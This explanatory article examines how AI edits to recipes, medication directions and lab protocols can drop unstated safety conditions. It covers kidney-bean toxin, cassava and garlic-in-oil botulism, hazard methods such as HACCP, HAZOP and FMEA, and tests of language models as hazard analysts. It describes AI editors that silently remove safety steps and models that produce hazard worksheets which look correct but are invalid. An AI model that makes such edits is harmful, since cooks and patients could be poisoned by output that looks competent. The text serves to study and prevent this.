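# Hidden safety constraints in AI edits to recipes, medication instructions and laboratory protocols

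## What a written procedure leaves unsaid

A procedure is a set of written steps, such as a recipe, the directions for a medicine or a laboratory protocol. Many procedures are safe only because of conditions that the text omits or states without explaining. A step may destroy a toxin, or a quantity may be the largest that is safe to handle. People often change procedures to suit the ingredients they have or the number of guests, and some now give this work to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more. The model can make the change they wanted and still remove a condition that made the original safe.

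Changing existing text is one of the main uses of these systems. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, summarising research on ChatGPT use up to June 2025, reported that writing made up 40% of work-related messages and that about two-thirds of writing messages concerned existing text. Those figures do not separate procedures from emails and essays.

### What an AI editor does

An edit is any requested change to an existing procedure. An AI editor is a language model, or a system built on one, that produces the changed version. *Tailoring with Targeted Precision* (Lal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the task formally. The inputs are a goal G, a procedure P and a hint H about the user's situation, such as "I live in an apartment". The output is a new procedure P′ that still reaches G and also fits H. This definition has no separate requirement for safety. If P was safe because of something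 that appears in neither G nor H, P′ can leave it out and still meet the specification.

A language model writes its answer a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the text before it, including the request and the original procedure. Nobody cooks the dish or runs the reaction during this process. Unless other software restricts the output, the model also rewrites the whole procedure, whereas a person would cross out a line. When Lal and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a model many generations behind today's, rewrite 40 how-to procedures, about 60% of the results had missing, extra, wrong or vague steps. In one bread recipe, the kneading came after the dough had gone into the baking pan. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that more recent models damage documents mostly by altering content wrongly and less by dropping it.

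Lal and colleagues' remedy was to have the model output only a list of insertions and replacements, which an ordinary program then applied, leaving every other line unchanged. This helps prevent accidental changes, but a line can become unsafe even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a user making fermented pickles has no canning salt and wants to use kosher salt, and the editor changes the name of the salt but not the number of tablespoons. Kosher salt has larger grains, so less of it fits in a tablespoon. Oklahoma State University Extension's *Canning and Pickling Salt* warns that the pickles then get too little salt and may not be safe.

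*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says requests should be interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. This balance is harder to strike when someone asks for half the salt in a sauerkraut recipe. Halving the salt makes the recipe unsafe, but quietly keeping the original amount overrules the user. For computer code, the document suggests pointing out other bugs without necessarily fixing them. Similarly, a note beside the recipe would alert the user to the problem with reducing the salt.

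### What counts as a hidden constraint

A hidden constraint is a condition that must hold for the procedure to be safe, but that neither the request nor the text identifies as a safety condition. The text may still mention it. Any sauerkraut recipe lists salt, for example, but a typical recipe card does not explain how the salt makes the food safe. According to Oklahoma State University Extension, the right concentration of salt holds back harmful bacteria and lets lactic acid bacteria grow, which make the acid that preserves the cabbage.

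It helps to keep this apart from three things that resemble it:

- An explicit instruction would be a line on the card reading "do not reduce the salt, it keeps the cabbage safe". An editor that halves the salt has then disobeyed the text, and anyone who compares the two versions can catch it.
- Caraway seeds are a matter of taste. Without them the sauerkraut is different and no more dangerous.
- A card that recommends vinegar of any strength for quick pickles contains a plain factual error. The mistake is on the page, and a reader with a good reference can correct it.

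When an edit breaks a hidden constraint, every sentence of the new text may be true.

The same safety constraint can be explicit in one text and hidden in another, even though the chemistry is unchanged. The US National Center for Home Food Preservation's *General Information on Fermenting* calls the salt in fermented foods "vital to safety" and tells readers not to cut back on it. If someone copies the recipe onto a card without that warning, the constraint is hidden from whoever edits the card next.

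AI researchers have studied two related ideas. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) studies requirements that "users expect but never explicitly state". For example, any sensible listener would understand that a request to delete old documents to free up space excludes active projects and files with no backup. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter start from what the user expects, but a hidden constraint may be one the user has never heard of.

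### Five hiding places

Often the constraint is in a step whose safety purpose nobody wrote down, such as boiling dried beans or soaking bitter cassava. Cassava is a staple root crop across much of Africa, and its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Soaking the roots for more than 72 hours removes about 90% of those compounds, according to *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*. In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling compared two neighbouring regions of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Women in one region, in a hurry to sell their cassava, soaked it for a single night, and konzo, a disease that abruptly and irreversibly paralyses the legs, occurred there. It did not occur in the other region, where people kept strictly to four nights.

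Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, counted 6,788 reported cases up to 2009 and thought the true number was much higher. They also noted that konzo strikes people whose diet is low in protein as well as high in cyanide-releasing compounds, that the evidence implicating cyanide comes mostly from comparisons between communities, and that no other source of cyanide is known to cause the same damage. The shortened soaking is therefore a likely contributor, but not a proven sole cause. No AI was involved, and the women were following custom rather than written instructions, but they made a very ordinary edit when they shortened the procedure.

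A constraint can also hide in a quantity, a material or a piece of equipment, as it does in the spoonful of kosher salt. Many constraints of this kind appear in laboratory writing. *The Protocol Gap*, a 2021 article, gives the example of "phosphate buffer", a solution that keeps acidity steady. The name doesn't specify the acidity, the concentration or the exact composition. The article also describes crucial steps that only one laboratory knows, sometimes because they depend on equipment or reagents missing from the literature. Replacing the equipment may also remove the step.

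Other constraints are in a different document or in small print. Quick pickles depend on vinegar of 5% acidity for safety, and Oklahoma State University Extension tells readers to check the bottle's label. If a recipe lists only "vinegar", the acidity is given only on the label. Researchers also leave details in another document when they write that a method was carried out "as previously described". *Reproducibility2020*, a 2017 report on the reliability of biomedical research, points out that they sometimes modify the earlier method without mentioning the changes in the paper. An editor who follows the reference then finds the wrong procedure.

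A fourth place to find what a procedure omits is in what colleagues tell each other. *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology* (Lynch, 2002) treats it as common knowledge among molecular biologists that protocols do not describe exactly what people do at the bench. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2000) describes a Moscow group that had reported for about twenty years that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, lose their energy extremely slowly. No laboratory outside Moscow could reproduce the measurement until the summer of 1999, after a member of the group had worked alongside physicists in Glasgow. One of the tricks was to hang the crystal on a very short thread. A published diagram had shown the short thread, but readers could easily assume the drawing was only schematic.

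In Glasgow, the missing knowledge led to lost time, but the consequences can be worse. A chemistry laboratory at Texas Tech University passed on a quantity limit only by word of mouth before an explosion there. Some researchers are trying to write such knowledge down. *These Graphene Experts Are Trying to Close the Reproducibility Gap*, a 2026 article, describes a template that requires authors to record small steps, variations in conditions and common problems. Two researchers who use it estimate that each procedure takes a full day to write up, which partly explains why most laboratories rely on word of mouth.

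Finally, the constraint may depend on facts about the user. Grapefruit juice is harmless to most people but risky for those who take certain cholesterol medicines. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors in India who corrected AI-written answers for cataract patients, some answers contained fasting instructions that suit general anaesthesia but not the local anaesthesia usually used for the operation there. Even a user who mentions a gluten allergy may leave the editor to work out which ingredients contain gluten. Lal and colleagues found that their best system still produced procedures that ignored hard requirements such as this allergy.

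### What each kind of edit disturbs

| Edit | Hiding places it tends to disturb | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Materials and quantities; facts about the user | Almond flour replaces wheat flour, and a guest has a nut allergy |
| Scale | Quantities and equipment; what colleagues tell each other | A doubled batch takes longer to heat through |
| Shorten | Steps with no stated safety purpose | One night of soaking replaces four |
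| Simplify | Small print; facts about the user | "Take with food unless your doctor has told you otherwise" becomes "take with food" |
| Change equipment | Equipment; steps with no stated safety purpose | A larger jar takes longer to reach a safe temperature at its centre |
| Combine | Facts about the user; other documents | Two cold remedies both contain paracetamol, and the merged schedule exceeds the daily limit |

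These are tendencies, and a single request often mixes several of them. Shortening and simplifying deserve separate rows, though people use the words loosely. Shortening removes steps, while simplifying usually keeps the steps but removes their conditions. These "unless" and "only if" clauses make a sentence hard to read, but they protect a minority of readers.

Some evidence suggests that models are poor at supplying such conditions unprompted. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), left some of them out of each prompt, and checked whether the models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied the missing requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather. The percentages are a poor guide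 to how a current AI editor would perform, because newer models have long surpassed those tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) and none of the tasks involved recipes or prescriptions. The gap between format and conditional requirements is more likely to persist, because a requirement that applies only in some cases is harder to guess than one that always applies.

### Why the text is weak evidence of its own reasons

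Recipes for canned green beans and sauerkraut both list salt. The cook can leave it out of the beans, where it adds flavour, but it is essential in the sauerkraut. The University of California's agricultural extension service, UC ANR, describes these as salt's "two different roles" in preserving food, but the wording of an ingredient list doesn't show which role the salt plays. A cook on a low-sodium diet might also reasonably use a salt substitute, which Penn State Extension's *Salt in Canning* calls unsafe in fermented foods.

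An editor therefore needs knowledge from outside the text. The knowledge needed for sauerkraut has been published many times, and a model's training data very probably include it, but the habits of one laboratory may not be published anywhere.

Trial and error is not a dependable substitute either. On the University of Notre Dame's page *How should people approach traditions?*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich imagines a mother who experiments with the traditional way of processing cassava and finds a shorter method that removes the bitter taste and saves her hours of work. Years later, her family develops chronic cyanide poisoning. Henrich calls the traditional steps "causally opaque", meaning that a person who performs them cannot readily infer what each one does. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier disagrees in part. In Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*,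 he points out that the early steps, up to and including boiling, remove most of the cyanide and have effects that anyone can notice.

Both can be right, but about different steps. While bitterness and poison decrease together, taste is a fair guide to how much poison remains. Once the bitterness has gone, the remaining steps look like wasted effort, and a person in a hurry would cut them. An editor therefore can't assume that a step with a good culinary reason has no safety reason too.

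### Constraints the user knows and constraints the user does not

Some constraints are hidden only from the editor. A user with an allergy, for example, may not think to mention it when asking to scale a cake recipe. Other constraints are hidden from the user too. Most people who swap one salt for another don't know that grain size matters.

Collins distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge, which passes between people by contact and not through written instructions. Concealed knowledge is what an expert leaves out on purpose or for lack of space. In mismatched salience, the expert doesn't realise that the other person needs to be told something, and the other person doesn't know what to ask. In both cases the expert could put the knowledge into words. With unrecognised knowledge, the expert does something a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit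 without either of them noticing.

Asking the user can recover only the constraints that the user knows, and the question has to be fairly specific, because "is there anything else I should know?" does not correct mismatched salience. For constraints the user does not know, the editor has to consult a reference, ask another person who does know, or run a physical test. Askell and colleagues describe something close to these unknown constraints when they list "background desiderata", implicit standards that a user might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals.

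Asking questions still helps somewhat, since a user can often supply a fact without knowing why it matters. Someone making pickles can report that their salt is kosher, for example. But the rule that kosher salt must be measured by weight has to come from a source such as Oklahoma State University Extension, and without that rule the editor would have no reason to ask about the salt.

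## A bean recipe moved to a slow cooker, analysed for hazards

The recipe below and its edited version are constructed examples. Someone gives an AI editor a recipe for chilli and asks for a version that can cook in a slow cooker during the working day. The original has four steps:

1. Soak 500 g of dried red kidney beans overnight, then drain them.
2. Cover the beans with fresh water, boil hard for 30 minutes and drain.
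3. Brown 500 g of minced beef with two onions.
4. Add the beans, tinned tomatoes and spices, and simmer for an hour.

The edited version has three:

1. Soak 500 g of dried red kidney beans overnight, then drain them.
2. Brown 500 g of minced beef with two onions.
3. Put everything in the slow cooker with the tomatoes and spices, and cook on low for eight hours.

The half hour of boiling in the original recipe destroyed a toxin, which the recipe never mentioned. A slow cooker is an electric pot that keeps food at a low heat for hours, and it may not get hot enough to do the same. The edit still looks competent because the slow cooker seems to replace both the boiling and the simmering, and the user has one less pan to wash.

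A leading model might well spot the problem, because warnings about kidney beans are easy to find online. People also make this mistake without AI. In DadCooksDinner's *Slow Cookers and Red Kidney Bean Poisoning*, a food blogger who hadn't known about the toxin retracts an old method (beans and water, eight hours on low) and adds a ten-minute boil at the start.

### What the boiling did

The toxin is phytohaemagglutinin (PHA), a lectin, or sugar-binding protein, that can attach to the cells lining the gut. The US Food and Drug Administration warns in the 2012 edition of its handbook of foodborne hazards, the *Bad Bug Book*, that as few as four or five raw beans can cause symptoms. Extreme nausea and vomiting usually begin one to three hours after the meal, followed by diarrhoea. Most people recover within hours, though some have needed hospital care.

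Laboratories measure PHA in haemagglutinating units (HAU), based on how strongly a sample clumps red blood cells. Raw kidney beans contain 20,000 to 70,000 HAU per gram, and fully cooked ones contain 200 to 400. In an experiment that the FDA cites, boiling at 100°C for ten minutes destroyed the toxin completely, but the agency tells consumers to boil the beans for at least 30 minutes. UC Master Food Preservers' *Cook Red Kidney Beans Safely to Destroy Toxicity* explains that the extra time ensures the beans themselves reach the right temperature and stay there long enough. This margin is also a hidden constraint, since an editor could cite the experiment to support cutting the boil from 30 minutes to ten.

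The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the World Health Organization (WHO) both advise boiling beans, but their recommended soaking and boiling times differ. EFSA assessed lectins in January 2026, and its *Lectins in food* recommends soaking for 6 to 12 hours, changing the water and boiling for at least half an hour at 100°C. The WHO suggests soaking for at least 12 hours and boiling for ten minutes, according to *Lectin Activity in Commonly Consumed Plant-Based Foods*, a 2021 article that notes a lack of clear guidelines.

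Studies of casseroles cooked in slow cookers found that the food often got no hotter than 75°C, so the FDA advises against using them for these beans at all. Some slow cookers may get hotter, but a user can't tell from a recipe whether theirs does. An older edition of the FDA's *Bad Bug Book* also said that heating to 80°C may make the beans five times as toxic as raw ones, but the argument against slow cookers doesn't depend on this claim, which the 2012 edition does not repeat.

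Eight hours of gentle heat does not necessarily make beans as safe as half an hour of boiling. In July 2018, cooks at a French naval base used a similar low-heat method, with no AI involved, and 200 of about 1,700 diners fell ill after lunch. Watier-Grillot, Larréché and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the outbreak in *From Foodborne Disease Outbreak (FBDO) to Investigation*. The kitchen had soaked raw red kidney beans for an hour and a half and kept them in an oven at 80°C overnight. The cooks then heated them with the other ingredients on a griddle for about 30 minutes, probably below 100°C.

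The raw beans measured 66,667 HAU per gram, near the top of the normal range. The investigators calculated that the beans in the chilli con carne still had at least 2,000. If that is about right, cooking had destroyed roughly 97% of the activity and people still became ill. The estimate is rough because little of the chilli was left to test. A meatless chilli made with the same beans tested below the detection limit, and the investigators thought the heat had probably reached some beans better than others. The evidence linking the illness to the chilli con carne is much stronger, since the odds of illness were about 33 times as high among people who had eaten it as among those who had not.

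EFSA also modelled a meal in which half of the lectins were still active and found a health concern for every age group. That estimate relies mostly on animal studies and on a single high measurement of PHA in beans, which EFSA's *Risks for human health related to the presence of plant lectins* lists as weaknesses. EFSA is still at least 95% certain that inadequately processed beans pose a risk.

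### HACCP begins with a list of hazards

Food manufacturers use a method called hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. The analyst lists the hazards, meaning the possible sources of harm, and finds the control step that removes each one or keeps it within bounds. An essential control step gets a safe limit, a measurable value that it must meet. The plan also states how someone will monitor the limit and what they will do if the process misses it. For the original chilli, the entry for PHA could read:

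- Hazard: PHA in the dried beans.
- Control step: boiling the soaked beans in fresh water.
- Safe limit: at least 30 minutes at 100°C.
- Monitoring: watch for a full boil and start the timer only then.
- Corrective action: if the boil stops, bring it back and start the 30 minutes again. If unboiled beans have already spent the day in the slow cooker, throw the chilli away.

The cook monitors time and temperature because no kitchen can measure PHA. Watier-Grillot and colleagues had trouble finding even a national laboratory that could.

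An analyst who compares this entry with the edited recipe sees the error immediately. The beans are the same, so the hazard remains, but soaking, browning and slow cooking do not control it. Someone who read only the new version would find nothing wrong with any of these steps.

But the method works only if PHA is on the list of hazards. An analyst who had never heard of it would think of bacteria in the minced beef and might set a minimum of 71°C, the temperature US authorities recommend for that meat. A chilli at 75°C would meet that limit, and the plan would look complete without PHA. Even specialists tend to think of bacteria first. The French investigators initially suspected *Clostridium perfringens*, a common cause of food poisoning, and took three months to work out the full explanation.

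Regulators address part of this problem by requiring evidence for each entry, and makers of preserved food turn to a process authority, an expert who sets the safe treatment. In an April 2026 newsletter, the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which oversees meat plants, said that plants may use a chatbot to look for scientific support but must then read, evaluate and keep the actual studies or guidelines (FSIS, 2026). FSIS recommends that this support identify the product studied, the hazard, the expected reduction, all the critical conditions, the steps that achieve the reduction and a way to monitor them. A chatbot also cannot replace the trained person who must develop the plan.

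The list of required details is also useful outside meat plants. "Boil kidney beans for ten minutes" is accurate for one experiment, but it omits whether the beans had soaked and how hot their centres became. EFSA produced its plain-language summary on lectins with Microsoft's Copilot, and its staff then reviewed it. The summary mentions soaking and boiling but gives no time or temperature. That is acceptable in a summary of a risk assessment, but a cook or an AI editor would need the fuller advice to find a safe limit.

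### HAZOP questions every step

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, works in the other direction. The analyst needs no list of hazards at the start. They take each step in turn, combine it with a set of guide words such as "no", "less", "other than" and "before", and ask what would happen if the step went wrong in that way. Engineers developed the method for chemical plants, but it suits written instructions as well, and the international standard from IEC (2016) includes a case study of a HAZOP on a procedure. Applied to the original chilli, it might produce these entries:

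| Guide word | Original step | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Boil for 30 minutes | The step disappears | PHA survives |
| Less | Boil for 30 minutes | The water only simmers, or the cook stops after five minutes | Some beans may keep enough PHA to cause illness |
| Less | Soak overnight | The beans soak for 90 minutes | Thirty minutes of boiling may be too short |
| Other than | Simmer on the stove | The chilli goes into a slow cooker | The food may never get hotter than 75°C |
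| Other than | Use dried beans | The cook uses canned beans | No danger from PHA, because the canner has already cooked them |
| Before | Add the beans to the sauce | The beans go in before they have boiled | All later heating depends on the slow cooker |

The soaking entry shows how the safety of one step can depend on an earlier one. *Legume lectin phytohemagglutinin reduces transepithelial electrical resistance*, a 2025 paper, gives the boiling time needed to destroy PHA as 30 minutes for beans soaked overnight and 60 minutes for unsoaked ones. An editor could therefore make the recipe less safe by shortening the soak, even without changing the boil.

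The analyst has to start from the original recipe. The edited version has no boiling step to combine with the guide word "no", so a HAZOP of that version alone would raise questions about soaking and browning but might never cover boiling. Industrial plants formally review alterations before they take effect, a practice called management of change, but most people who edit a recipe have only the two texts.

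Suppose again that the analyst has never heard of PHA. They would still ask what happens without the boil, and would probably write that the beans stay firmer and need longer in the pot. That answer is wrong, but because the question is written down, the answer can be corrected by a colleague or from a reference. This is the main advantage of HAZOP over HACCP for finding hidden constraints. Its disadvantage is the amount of work, since four steps and four guide words give 16 combinations, most of them uninteresting, and a real laboratory protocol may have dozens of steps.

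The table also contains a way to fix the edit. Illinois Extension's *Kidney beans and slow cookers* (2024) confirms that canned kidney beans are safe in a slow cooker without further boiling. A user who prefers dried beans can boil them for 30 minutes in advance, since boiled beans keep for up to four days in the refrigerator. Either version still cooks while the user is at work, which was the point of the request. The editor also has to explain why the beans are boiled, so that the next person to shorten the recipe doesn't remove that step.

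### FMEA ranks what could fail

Neither method so far gives the analyst a way to decide which problem to deal with first. Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, adds a ranking. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a bottom-up approach: the analyst considers how each part could fail and predicts the effects. Each failure then gets three scores, usually from 1 to 10, for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice in time. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

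RPN = S × O × D

The scores below are illustrative and do not come from any study. They apply to slow-cooker versions of chilli recipes in general, so occurrence means how often such an edit would go wrong in this way.

| Failure | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil missing, scored by an analyst who knows about PHA | 7 | 2 | 9 | 126 |
| Boil missing, scored by an analyst who thinks boiling only softens beans | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
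| Sauce too watery | 3 | 9 | 5 | 135 |

The first two rows describe the same failure. An analyst who doesn't know about PHA sees a minor fault that anyone can detect by biting into a bean, and scores it 8 instead of 126. The low score then gives the team a reason to ignore the one failure that can make people ill, whereas a blank entry might have prompted someone to ask about it.

In the third row, a watery sauce outranks a poisoning because it is much more common, and this weakness remains even when the analyst knows everything. The scores are ranks. Severity 8 is worse than severity 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, and multiplication treats the ranks as measured amounts. In the first row, raising the occurrence score by one point adds 63 to the product, while raising severity by one point adds only 18. Occurrence is also the score that a home cook or an AI editor can do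 little more than guess.

This happens in professional rankings too. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, scored possible failures in the use of software that plans radiotherapy. Biased output for some ethnic groups had a severity of 5 and a product of 105, so it ranked above two failures with a severity of 9 and a product of 90. In one of those two, someone other than an oncologist accepts a prescription. A simple safeguard is to review every failure with a high severity score, whatever its product.

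### Language models as hazard analysts

All three methods depend on facts that the procedure leaves out. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about beans and many other subjects, so they are obvious candidates to supply these facts. Ferguson (2026), in *Insights on Artificial Intelligence Use in Food Safety*, writes that people at food companies are already quietly using AI to write HACCP plans, even where their companies insist that they do not. The published tests mostly involve older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so the kinds of mistake the models made matter more than their scores.

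In *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, Verburg-Hamlett (2026), a food-safety specialist at the University of Idaho, asked ChatGPT for three documents that food processors commonly need. She used one short prompt for each and graded the answers section by section. Correct sections received 1 point, potentially misleading sections 0.5 and incorrect sections 0, though many sections received 0.75. The supplier questionnaire scored 82.1%, the pest-control programme 86.1% and the internal audit policy 97.7%. These documents are prerequisite programmes, the general routines that support a HACCP plan, so the test did not assess whether ChatGPT could find the hazards in a recipe. Verburg-Hamlett had tried hazard analysis in a 2024 bulletin, which included one for raw milk, and found some of the results promising while others "fell significantly short".

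The pest-control programme contained the most serious mistakes. It put bait stations along the inside walls and monitoring blocks in the production areas, although both are strictly for outdoor use and only live traps belong indoors. It also banned all pesticide use during production. Verburg-Hamlett proposed instead requiring every application to avoid contaminating food, equipment and packaging, because many plants run day and night and pest controllers often treat doorways and walls with residual sprays. The programme also failed to require a record of each pesticide's lot number.

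The supplier questionnaire's problems were mostly omissions. It asked whether the supplier had allergen controls, but not which major allergens the product contained or whether the factory processed them on the same lines. A buyer could therefore file a completed form without learning that an ingredient shared a line with peanuts. It also didn't ask the supplier to explain its lot codes, which a company needs in order to trace and recall a bad batch. The question about HACCP plans was out of date, because current US rules may require more than a traditional plan.

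The percentages don't show how much these errors differ in importance. The section with the indoor bait lost half a point, as did a section whose main fault was putting the pest controller's contact details in the policy, where they would need updating with every change of contractor. A programme can therefore score 86.1% with rodent bait inside the building. An average can hide a serious error just as a product can, as with the watery sauce. The scores also don't measure how much the answers vary, because one person graded one answer to each prompt.

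The gap between looking correct and being correct was even wider in a HAZOP experiment. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and the same standard prompt, then compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' version, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. HAZOP worksheets use a fixed layout and a small vocabulary, so a false entry can look much like a true one.

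Gemini produced the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the study, only about 13 of those would be valid, and an engineer would have to read all of them to find those 13. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedural, meaning they relied on people following instructions. In the chilli example, a procedural safeguard would be a note reading "remember to boil the beans", whereas switching to canned beans would remove the danger even if nobody read the note.

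Tests of other methods had similar results. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two broader kinds of safety analysis on their own and found weaknesses in both. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models sensor readings from 60 scenarios. The models almost always detected a single reading that exceeded its limit, but they gave no early warning when several readings were high and each was still below its limit. A kitchen has similar combinations, such as a very full pot on a low setting under a lid that someone keeps lifting. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis in the car industry, points out that most research on models in safety engineering still consists of case studies.

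The most encouraging result comes from a study in which people judged the models' suggestions. Nair and colleagues had medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers use four models to suggest ways in which the use of their radiotherapy software could fail. Two expert analyses had already covered the same software. Of the models' 190 suggestions, the team rejected 44 as irrelevant or too vague and 67 as duplicates. The remaining 79 were not in the earlier analyses, and three of them passed the team's threshold for high risk. The most serious was that staff would skip their own checks because they assumed the software had already made them. Someone cooking from an AI-edited recipe could just as easily make the same mistake.

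The models were much less useful for scoring. Their average risk priority number for the 79 failures was 110, against 36 from the experts, mainly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. Part of the gap arose because, when two models suggested the same failure, the team kept the version with the higher number. There is also no record of actual accidents against which to check either set of scores. But the scores did not affect the list of 79 new failures, because the team compiled it by reading each suggestion and deciding whether it could really happen.

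## Garlic in oil and the loss of refrigeration or acid

The chilli became dangerous when an edit removed a step, but garlic in oil can become dangerous even if the cook follows every line of the recipe, because the toxin forms later, in the jar. A dressing of chopped garlic and olive oil is harmless on the day it is made. After some weeks in a kitchen cupboard, it may contain botulinum toxin, which paralyses muscles, including the ones used for breathing.

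The toxin comes from *Clostridium botulinum*, a soil bacterium that survives harsh conditions as tough, dormant spores. Solomon and Kautter (1988), in *Outgrowth and toxin production by Clostridium botulinum in bottled chopped garlic*, isolated five strains from 115 bulbs of fresh garlic. Spores on a garlic clove normally stay dormant because they cannot grow where there is oxygen. *Current Food Safety Issues of Home-prepared Vegetables and Herbs Stored in Oil* (Nummer, Schaffner and colleagues, 2011) lists four conditions for the toxin to form: spores, no oxygen, a pH above 4.6 and enough available water. The strains with the most heat-resistant spores also need a temperature of at least 10°C to grow.

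Garlic carries *Clostridium botulinum* spores, contains water and has very little acid. Air keeps the bacteria from growing in garlic on a chopping board, but oil seals out the air. Plain oil is safe because the bacteria cannot grow in it, as UC Davis explains in its advice to food businesses. A jar of garlic in oil left on the counter is also warm enough for them to grow.

*C. botulinum* cannot grow at pH 4.6 or below, where lower numbers mean more acid. Its spores may survive in the acid, but they do no harm in the food as long as they stay dormant. The acid has to reach the inside of the garlic, and a splash of vinegar in the oil may not do that. *Acidification of Garlic and Herbs for Consumer Preparation of Infused Oils* (Abo, Bevan and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for home cooks, who soak the chopped garlic for 24 hours in three times its weight of a 3% citric acid solution before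 adding any oil.

People can't tell by sight or smell whether garlic in oil has become toxic. Solomon and Kautter added botulinum spores to jars of commercial chopped garlic in soybean oil and kept some of them at 35°C. With one spore per gram, toxin appeared in 15 days for type A strains and 20 days for type B. The garlic looked and smelled acceptable even when it was highly toxic. Tasting food to check it is also dangerous. *Inadequate Refrigeration of Some Commercial Foods* (Edmunds, Vugia and colleagues, 2022) describes botulism cases including two people who only tasted a spoiled potato soup and threw the rest away.

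### Two outbreaks and a change of formula

In the summer of 1985, a restaurant in Vancouver served sandwiches made with commercial chopped garlic in soybean oil. *Foodborne Botulism in Canada, 1985–2005* reports that 37 people got botulism, though some other accounts give 36. Of the 37, 24 went to hospital and none died. According to *Botulism from chopped garlic* (1988), doctors recognised the outbreak only after two teenage sisters in Montreal were correctly diagnosed. Doctors had earlier mistaken the illness for myasthenia gravis, a chronic muscle disease, in six patients, for psychiatric disorders in four and for stroke in three. The patients had scattered across at least eight provinces and states in three countries. Nobody had previously suspected chopped garlic of causing botulism, and investigators identified it as the source by comparing what sick and healthy people had eaten.

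The garlic had stood at room temperature for eight months, although its label called for refrigeration. The FDA judged the product safe if refrigerated as directed, so it stayed on sale in the United States, according to the CDC report *International Outbreak of Restaurant-Associated Botulism*. In HACCP terms, refrigeration was the only control step, and it depended on whoever unpacked the delivery.

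In February 1989, three people in Kingston, New York, developed botulism after a dinner with garlic bread. Morse, Pickard and colleagues (1990), in *Garlic-in-oil associated botulism*, report that the leftover garlic in oil contained large amounts of the bacteria and the toxin. Its pH was 5.7, well above the 4.6 limit. This jar also had "Keep Refrigerated" on its label, according to the FDA's *Chopped Garlic in Oil Mixes* (1989). A consumer summary of the 1990 paper adds that the words were in small print and that the same company had made the Vancouver product. Accounts of how long the jar had been at room temperature range from about three months to several years.

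The FDA first responded in early March by asking producers to review their formulas and labels, and it suggested more prominent wording, such as "Requires Refrigeration for Safety". About six weeks later, it ordered producers to stop making garlic-in-oil mixes that depended on refrigeration and lacked protective ingredients, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported. The agency was concerned that many shoppers and shopkeepers might think the product would keep without refrigeration, according to The Press' *Botulism report* (1989). From then on, commercial garlic in oil had to contain acid or another ingredient that stops the bacteria from growing.

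Edmunds and colleagues found no reports of US botulism cases linked to commercial garlic in oil after that outbreak. They counted 37 cases between 1994 and 2021, four of them fatal, from other commercial foods that had not been kept cold, including clam chowder and carrot juice. At least 11 of the products had "keep refrigerated" on their labels. In Colorado in 2019, four people fell ill and one died after eating a packaged potato dish that had stood on a counter for 15 days. One of the four had found it in an unrefrigerated part of the shop and assumed it could stay at room temperature. The instruction to refrigerate it was on the outer sleeve but not on the individual packs inside.

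Two outbreaks are too few to prove that the acid prevented a third. But home-made garlic in oil continued to cause botulism, so the hazard had not gone away. *Foodborne Botulism in the United States, 1990–2000* lists such cases in California in 1991 and in Florida in 1999. Other vegetables in oil carry the same risk. *Molecular Typing of Clostridium botulinum Isolated from Chili Pepper Preserves* describes three members of an Italian household who fell ill in May 2025 after eating home-made chilli peppers in oil.

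The new rule made safety depend on the food's composition rather than on an instruction that people could miss, which protects someone who forgets to refrigerate the jar. However, recipe edits can change the composition. On a modern jar's label, citric or phosphoric acid looks like any other additive, and an AI editor asked for a home-made version "without the chemicals" could remove it along with the rest. The new version would depend on refrigeration again, and the cook might not know it.

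An editor adding a storage time would have several to choose from. Nummer and colleagues compared advice from US university extension services and found limits for refrigerated mixtures ranging from three days to three weeks. Health Canada's *Garlic-In-Oil* allows one week. Nummer and colleagues recommend freezing the mixture or refrigerating it for no more than four days. They chose a short limit partly because home refrigerators are often too warm. In a survey of 939 in the United States, 27.4% were above 5°C. The UK's Food Standards Agency is more cautious still, warning on its page *Botulism (Clostridium botulinum)* that bottling garlic in oil at home can be risky because the necessary level of control is difficult to achieve.

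### A Gemini user's garlic oil

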